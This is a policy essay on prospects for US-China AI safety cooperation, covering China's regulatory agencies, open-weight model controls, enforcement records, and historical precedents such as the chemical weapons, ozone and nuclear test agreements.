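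| Measure | Binding? | Testing for severe risks | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | Yes, for public services | No set test | Names of registered services |
| Cybersecurity Law's AI clause | No specific duty for companies | None required | Text of the law |
| Framework 3.0 | No | Recommended | Text of the framework |
| Company commitments | No | Promised | What companies choose to publish |
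| CAICT's tests | No | Some | Mostly anonymous results |

Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing who has advised on AI legislation, said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming of frontier models. She said the rules mainly depend on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

### Many agencies, no evaluator

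If American testers warned Beijing that a new Chinese model could help someone design a dangerous virus, the foreign ministry would probably receive the warning but could not assess it. The CAC could keep the model from the Chinese public, the commerce ministry could restrict its export, and the police and state security ministries could investigate its misuse. The industry ministry helps set technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans data centres. Asia Society found that none of these bodies both specialises in evaluating frontier risks and has authority across all these areas.

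The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is a network of existing institutes and does not test models itself, so it is not the evaluator China lacks. Some of its members do test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing frontier risks, published in 2025. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner for American officials.

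TC260's working group on AI safety includes more of the necessary people. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, its 2026 chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency centre, a police research institute and a state centre for evaluating information security. At the group's first meeting, Zhou proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. The group could plausibly become an evaluator, but for now it writes standards and cannot stop a release.

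### The authority a counterpart would need

To carry out a testing agreement, a Chinese agency would need the power to make laboratories submit unreleased models and to block the release of any that fail. To enforce a training limit, it would also need access to computing records and the power to switch off chips, including those in state companies' data centres. The commerce and foreign ministries can negotiate with Washington, but Asia Society says they cannot align the military, security, industrial and planning agencies that would have to cooperate. He Lifeng, the vice-premier who has led the talks with Bessent, oversees finance and trade with the United States, while another vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology.

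The agency would also need legal permission to show foreigners what it found. Since 2023, China's Counter-Espionage Law has covered data relating to national security and interests, not just state secrets. An engineer who gave an American inspector a data centre's logs could be prosecuted unless another law clearly allowed it.

Chinese scholars have drafted general AI laws that could fill some of these gaps. One from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would protect employees who report safety problems, with a penalty of at least 12 months' wages for retaliation, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. That would help inspectors who depend on whistleblowers. The drafts have no official status but may influence later legislation. China's 2021 privacy law bears some resemblance to an expert draft that a scholar led in 2019.

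### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai, as reported in the Henan government's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026). The next day Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference there. He said AI was advancing so fast that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

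Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference contained his first known reference to loss of control specifically over AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. She is not sure he means the same thing as AI safety researchers, since Chinese officials also use "control" for political control and for reliance on domestic technology. A major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also in the DigiChina piece, expects the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

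In the same speech, Xi urged countries to "seize the rare and historic opportunity" of open-source AI (Aaj TV, *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order*, 2026). *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes access to Chinese models as the main benefit that the new organisation offers developing countries. If Beijing later agreed with Washington to hold back its best models, it would withdraw part of that offer. Trivium China (2026) doubts that the organisation will gain much influence, because Beijing has launched and abandoned similar bodies before.

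### Weights that cannot be recalled

Open weights are the hardest domestic question for Beijing, because it would have to enforce any rule before a model's weights are first uploaded. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that the government could stop companies from publishing weights. He concludes that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

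Cheung and Wang explain how Beijing benefits from the publication of Chinese models. Developers around the world improve the models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of computing power, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to them. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run the models on their own computers, where no foreign supplier can cut off access. But Beijing could keep this last benefit without publishing the models worldwide by licensing the weights to selected users inside China.

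An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publication changes little, because few people have the computing power to run the largest models on a threatening scale. The United States has enough, but it also has stronger models of its own. This argument is less convincing now that Epoch's researchers have used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox so cheaply.

Beijing has begun to consider limiting who can access Chinese AI models. In early July Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). In May the legal scholar Chen Bing had proposed a three-tier system. Developers would register ordinary open-source models with the government. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Companies would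 generally have to keep private any models with core national security technology. By late July a commentary account run by state television was explaining this approach to the public.

On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In the draft, the government also exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

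These controls would help implement an agreement but would not be enough on their own. A company could still sell a dangerous model online to foreign customers, and the exemption for public technology could reward a company that published its weights before the rules took effect. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* describes the controls in a headline as "not the end of open weight". Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the public consultation on the draft was still open.

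Webster thinks a cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model, or proof that a model could help create a new pathogen, might change Beijing's mind. He adds that Chinese officials may expect American laboratories to encounter new dangers first, giving Beijing time to block a release. Relying on that would be risky, because Chinese models are only months behind and an American company might keep its discovery secret. It would be better for an agreement to require companies to keep the weights private until testers had finished. Z.ai showed that this is practical when it gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners before publishing it.

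### How quickly Beijing can act

The case of the ride-hailing company Didi supports the view that Beijing can make companies comply quickly. Didi sold shares in New York on 30 June 2021. The Cyberspace Administration of China opened a security review two days later, and two days after that it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. In 2022 it fined Didi about $1.2 billion. More recently, Chinese technology companies held off buying Nvidia's H200 chips when Beijing told them to.

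Washington can also act within days, as it did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Beijing's larger advantage is in making rules. The CAC published a draft regulation on AI companions in December 2025. The final version, which it issued with four other agencies in April 2026, took effect in July. Congress had passed no comparable law on frontier AI in the three years since the Bletchley summit.

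However, the rule on AI companions became weaker between the draft and the final version. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final version covered fewer services. It also replaced a requirement that a person take over in emergencies, such as when a user has suicidal thoughts, with a softer duty. Officials may have had good reasons for these changes, which generally made compliance easier. But if they softened a rule that China had promised Washington it would adopt, the result might breach the agreement.

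### Local officials and missing evidence

Companies and local officials do not always do what Beijing wants. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into air-quality monitors to make the air seem cleaner. Courts later jailed them. A local government that depends on a data centre for jobs and tax revenue might similarly help its operator hide a training run from national inspectors.

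A larger case involved CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, China had to end production for most uses by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that global emissions had been rising for several years. They used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. A non-profit group had found foam manufacturers there using the banned gas because it was cheap. The Chinese government increased inspections, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen sharply.

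The central government could therefore enforce the ban once foreigners had exposed the problem, but its own checks had not prevented years of violations. Monitoring AI would be harder, because a training run releases nothing that a sensor in South Korea could detect. If the American government relied on Beijing's assurances, it might be trusting officials who did not know about the violation.

China's courts would add little evidence. They answer to the Communist Party, so a company has little chance of publicly contesting an important government order. This makes enforcement faster but leaves fewer records for outsiders. When the Cyberspace Administration of China fined Didi, it published a list of privacy violations but withheld details of the national security violations. In a similar AI case, the United States might learn that a company had broken a rule without learning whether it had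 exceeded a training limit.

According to Asia Society, a commission under China's Central Military Commission uses local teams to find commercial breakthroughs and connect them with military users. The CAC's registration system would not cover a model that a company developed only for the armed forces. A Chinese counterpart would therefore need a clear order from the Party leadership that the limit also applies to military data centres, and inspectors would need some way to check those centres. The United States would have to accept the same rule for the Pentagon.

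### China's record on chemical weapons

China has already accepted international inspectors at commercial sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, ratified the convention in April 1997, and declared its former chemical weapons production facilities. Inspectors have since visited Chinese sites hundreds of times. A national authority, now in the industry ministry, deals with the inspectors and the companies. This shows that China can set up the kind of central authority an AI agreement would need, and can let foreign inspectors into private factories.

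The record elsewhere is less reassuring. In May 1997 the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals for helping Iran's chemical weapons programme, but said it had no evidence that the Chinese government was involved. In recent years the State Department has said it cannot certify China's compliance with the convention, citing Chinese research on toxins and drugs that could have military uses, including work at military institutes. These are American accusations, and no challenge inspection has tested them.

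Beijing also has reason to distrust such accusations. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of delay, inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia with American experts present and found none. Washington refused to apologise. If American intelligence reported a secret data centre, Chinese officials would probably remember the *Yinhe*, and they might refuse a visit even if the building contained nothing forbidden.

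## Whether domestic rules must come before an agreement

Neither country could carry out a serious AI agreement under its present laws. The US government has no clear power to stop a domestic training run, and China has no agency that can both judge whether a model is dangerous and block it. It may therefore seem that each government should put its own rules in place before it negotiates.

The strongest case for putting domestic rules first is that without them, a president would be promising things he could not order American companies to do. He would also be asking China for restraint that those companies did not practise, and relying on inspection methods that no American regulator had tried. None of these problems is a good reason to put off talks. The law has to be in force only by the day a promise takes effect, though inspection methods should be tried before negotiators settle the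 details. A visible start on domestic rules would make American requests more credible.

### Promising what a government can order

Suppose a president promised that from 1 January no American company would start a training run above 10²⁶ operations. If Congress had passed no law, a company could start one on 2 January and put the United States in breach. The problem is smaller for the incident channel, because officials can at least pass on whatever they already know.

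The US government can already take a model offline, as it did with two of Anthropic's for 18 days in June 2026. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls for options between a shutdown and inaction. Under an agreement, the government would need such options, for example the power to demand a report, order a test or delay a training run.

The two countries can sign an agreement before these powers exist. It can be written to take effect only after both have passed the necessary laws and notified each other, and the laws can start on the same date so that neither country's companies are bound alone. Beijing would still risk Congress never acting, but a pending bill with support from both parties would reduce that risk.

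### Beijing's condition for the September talks

Chinese state television has made the credibility argument most directly. On 30 August 2026, three weeks before the New York session, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with China Central Television, set out conditions for the talks. The account often signals official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). It called for the two sides to decide jointly what counts as a genuine security threat, and for proof, before any "substantive" discussions, that American companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

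Washington "must first prove that the rules are equally effective against its own companies", according to a translation by the website Geopolitechs that the Center for American Progress quotes. The translated text suggests that before asking China to restrict model releases, the United States should investigate its own companies, subject them to third-party audits, and publish the rules of their "identification mechanisms". The quoted passage does not explain that phrase, which may refer to how Anthropic identifies Chinese-controlled customers, whom it has refused to serve since 2025.

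The Center replies that this condition is "mostly already achieved". It cites the limits Washington had placed on Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases and the audits Illinois will require. Washington had also exempted Chinese open-weight models from its review framework, so Chinese models faced fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident.

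This is a good answer to the charge that Washington restrains only foreigners, but "mostly" overstates it. The review framework was secret, and the Illinois audits are more than a year away. Taking a model offline for 18 days proves that the government can act against a company without proving that the company has to follow a standing rule. Publishing the framework and requiring audits in federal law would be much better proof.

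Beijing would struggle to meet its own condition, because Chinese rules do not require regular tests for severe risks and most of the test results that CAICT publishes are anonymous. Chinese officials attended the New York session in September and agreed to the incident channel without getting everything demanded in the post. Beijing therefore did not strictly require the condition for modest steps, although it could still insist on it before accepting a limit on training.

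It is harder to say whether restraint at home would persuade the other side to follow. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, whom the Center quotes, thinks the United States can influence China by being honest about what it observes in its own models and how it responds. China's example has not had much effect on Washington. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, credits China with the world's most extensive AI regulations, yet Congress has not passed comparable ones. This is only weak evidence that restraint fails to persuade, since China's rules mostly control information, and Washington might respond differently to Chinese limits on dangerous abilities.

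An offer of restraint is also less persuasive when it comes with a demand to hold the other side back. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry responded to his wish to curb Chinese AI (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

### Trying out inspections at home

The best reason to start on domestic rules early is that negotiators do not yet know what an agreement should measure. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht points out that the industry has not agreed on what "paced" development means, which might depend on a model's abilities or on how a company divides its computing power. Scott Singer adds that nobody yet knows which verification methods are technically possible or most useful. Negotiators who chose a measure now might pick one that is easy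 to fake.

Practice inspections helped with a similar problem during the negotiations on chemical weapons. In the late 1980s, the United States held a trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, and Britain held several at its own military sites, including sensitive ones. British officials wanted to know how much an inspector could see without learning unrelated secrets. The British trials helped shape the rules on "managed access", under which a host may cover equipment, switch off computer screens or limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random.

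These trials required no new law, and governments ran them while their diplomats were negotiating. Similar work is starting in AI. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators embedded in the company. The Institute for Progress recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly build the technical capacity for verification. But an evaluator inside a cooperative company learns little about how a hostile government might deceive inspectors, so experts would still have to test the monitoring system by attacking it, as Daley proposes.

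### The case for a deal first

Nur Laiq of New York University's Center on International Cooperation argues in *Want AI Regulation? Sign a US-China AI Deal First* that an agreement should come before domestic rules. She compares today's AI competition to a nuclear build-up in which private laboratories raced to make bombs without any rules. If fear of China keeps Congress from regulating AI, a deal that reduced that fear could make domestic laws possible.

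Bessent expressed that fear on 8 September 2026, when he ruled out a pause because the Chinese would not pause. He also said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). The Center for American Progress says his remark about pausing could mean either that Chinese cooperation might change his mind or that he would oppose a pause whatever China did.

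Bessent's argument is strongest against rules that would make the United States lose its lead, and much weaker against requiring companies to report incidents, protect their model weights and submit models for testing, because these duties slow development little. Thorbecke (2026) observes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Silicon Valley leaders often cite China as the reason they cannot slow down, although the strongest pressure seems to come from their American rivals. A federal law that bound all the American companies would relieve some of that pressure without an agreement with China.

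Public opinion may give Congress some room to act first. In an Associated Press-NORC poll that josefely quotes, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said at about the right speed and 8 per cent said too slowly. But people who think AI is developing too fast may still oppose a slowdown that China does not join.

### What happens if each side waits

If the United States waits for China to accept limits and China waits for the United States to regulate its companies, neither will act. A better order of steps might help, depending on what each government would gain by racing while the other held back. The table gives invented values to one country's possible outcomes.

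| This country's choice | The other country regulates | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 or 4 | 1 |

Suppose each government gets 3 if both regulate, 1 if both race, and 0 if it regulates while the other races. Suppose also that racing while the other regulates is worth 2, perhaps because an accident in a hurried project could hurt everyone. Each government would then prefer to regulate if it expected the other to do the same. If *q* is the chance that the other regulates, regulating is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so regulating is better once *q* exceeds one half. A public law with real penalties in one country would help by giving the other country's government a reason to raise its estimate of *q*.

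If racing while the other holds back is worth 4, perhaps because the lead would be decisive, each government does better by racing whatever the other does. That problem remains whether they pass domestic laws before or after signing an agreement. Both governments would need monitoring and penalties strong enough to deter cheating.

Waiting is also risky because relations may get worse in the meantime. Tsinghua CISS, a university research centre in Beijing, describes a series of reciprocal measures that could undermine the dialogue. Washington has expanded its sanctions and export controls. A Chinese government database reported an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned the model from internal use.

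### Rules worth having whatever China does

The simplest way to avoid the deadlock is to begin with rules that a country would want anyway. Sheehan calls this "AI safety in parallel". As in MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal, the two governments would compare methods without bargaining, and binding agreements would be a bonus. Sheehan suggests that a technique which made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary.

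Sheehan thinks these exchanges would show whether the other side's officials had thought seriously about a risk, which would help predict what they might do. He does not expect the exchanges to create trust in the other side's intentions. He also wants Washington to refuse to loosen chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety measures, because a government that acted only to win a concession would do the work half-heartedly.

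Parallel rules could give each country the testers and incident reports that a later agreement would need. They would not produce a limit on training that neither country would accept alone, and Sheehan concedes that his approach may be insufficient. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, warns that focusing only on what the two governments can agree on today could leave them with obsolete rules. Review dates in each country's laws would reduce that danger.

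### Laws that tighten when the other side acts

Congress could also write a limit that takes effect only if China adopts an equivalent one. For example, a law might make American companies wait 14 days before using a new model in research, and lengthen the wait to 90 days once China had imposed the same rule and monitors could check it. If China later dropped the rule, the American wait would return to 14 days.

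Congress set a precedent with a 1992 law that prohibited American underground nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, which lifted the prohibition, but the United States did not resume testing. The condition was easy to apply because both countries announced their explosions and seismometers around the world could detect them. A law that depended on China not carrying out a secret AI training run would be much harder to apply.

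Someone would also have to decide whether the condition had been met. The US Supreme Court has allowed Congress to leave such findings to the president since *Field v. Clark* (1892), a case about tariffs that depended on how other countries treated American goods. But a president who disliked the longer wait could refuse to find that China had complied. Congress could ask an expert body for a public finding by a fixed date and require the president to explain any disagreement. Beijing could both issue and suspend a matching regulation more quickly, so Washington would want to know what evidence would justify a suspension.

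### Short delays as an opening offer

A government can also hold back for a limited time and invite the other to follow. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the partial test ban. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. Kennedy's announcement probably succeeded where Gorbachev's pause failed largely because both sides were already close to a treaty in 1963.

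A short AI delay would slow American companies only slightly, because researchers can keep working with their previous model. If each 60-day wait set the companies back by 12 days, they would lose the 93-day lead that Raschka measured in early December after about eight waits, which would take at least 16 months, provided Chinese companies kept to their previous pace. Washington could therefore try one or two delays and stop if Beijing did not respond. The offer would be more convincing if outsiders could confirm that companies were waiting.

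### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) combines several of these approaches. It proposes that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other companies. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where the law made such an agreement difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

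Amodei wrote that the steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order", so his plan does not require Washington to finish regulating before it talks to China. The embedded evaluators would provide practice in verification before Congress or Beijing acts. Common rules among democracies could create much of the legal capacity that an agreement needs. Beijing could also see those rules as directed against it, especially since Amodei's November essay again paired coordination with strict export controls. Inviting Chinese experts early to observe verification trials might make later coordination easier.

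Leicht describes a more orderly sequence in which companies agree on a standard and how to check it, and the government then turns the standard into law and eventually seeks to extend it abroad. He warns that if even one major developer refused to join, almost as much risk would remain. In September he saw little interest from Trump and thought Congress was unlikely to act in time, so insisting on this sequence could mean a long wait. Singer thinks Beijing's rejection of a slowdown probably reflects geopolitics and may change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Washington would benefit from having tested some verification methods by then.

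### Ozone: a partial ban before the treaty

American policy on the ozone layer is the best precedent for acting at home first. In 1978 the United States took a low-cost first step by banning most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that scientists suspected of destroying ozone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 went further and required its members to halve their use of the main CFCs. Congress did not pass the detailed American phase-out until 1990, after the treaty.

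The early ban on CFC aerosols gave American negotiators a record to cite, but it also made them less flexible. In the mid-1980s the United States and its partners wanted other countries to adopt the same ban, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity like the one it already had. Each side was proposing what it had already done at home, and they failed to agree on any controls in 1985. If Washington passed a law based on compute while Beijing built a system for approving models, they could have the same difficulty agreeing.

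The American ban on CFC aerosols cost manufacturers little because they could switch to other propellants or pumps, and no country gained a strategic advantage by using CFC aerosols for a few more years. Frontier AI has no such substitute, and a country that kept developing it after others stopped might gain a great deal.

### Chemical weapons: signature before the law

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a country can sign an agreement before passing the laws to implement it. The United States signed in January 1993, and the Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, just before it entered into force. Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and international inspections of American commercial plants began only in 2000, so for about three years the United States belonged to the treaty without being ready to accept its industrial inspections. China signed on the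 same day as the United States but issued its main regulations before it ratified.

The treaty survived the American delay, partly because many other countries were carrying it out. An AI agreement between only two countries would be more fragile, because if one failed to carry it out, the other might stop complying at once. More than five and a half years also passed between the American signature and the implementing law, and AI changes too fast for such a delay. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year for that long, developers would need about one thirty-thousandth as many operations to train an equally capable model. A training limit negotiated at the start would be useless by the time Congress passed a law to enforce it, so the law would have to be nearly ready at signature and allow regulators to adjust the limit.

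### Climate: the Senate's condition

In July 1997, five months before countries adopted the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution that set conditions on any such treaty. The resolution opposed limits on American emissions unless developing countries, including China, also accepted specific commitments in the same period. The protocol set no such limits for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate.

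The resolution was not binding, but it showed negotiators what the Senate would reject. The Senate had been more flexible in 1988, when it approved the Montreal Protocol on ozone without a dissenting vote, although the treaty let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years. Senators may therefore accept different deadlines when American costs are low, but an AI deal that let Chinese companies catch up while American companies waited would probably remind them more of Kyoto. For this reason, negotiators should consult the Senate early, whether or not Congress has regulated American companies yet.

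In November 2014 the United States and China got around the dispute over who should go first when Presidents Obama and Xi announced national climate targets together. The United States would cut emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from their 2005 level by 2025, and China's emissions would peak around 2030. Each country chose its own target and relied on its own policies to meet it. The American commitment proved fragile, because the Supreme Court suspended Obama's main rule on power stations in 2016 and Trump announced the following year that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement.

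The two governments could announce AI testing laws in the same way, and a statute would be more durable than a rule that one president can drop. The method is less suited to a limit on training, because a country that broke the limit for six months might finish a model that the other side had promised not to build. Missing a climate target for a few years gives a country little power over its rival, and outsiders can estimate its emissions from the fuel it burns.
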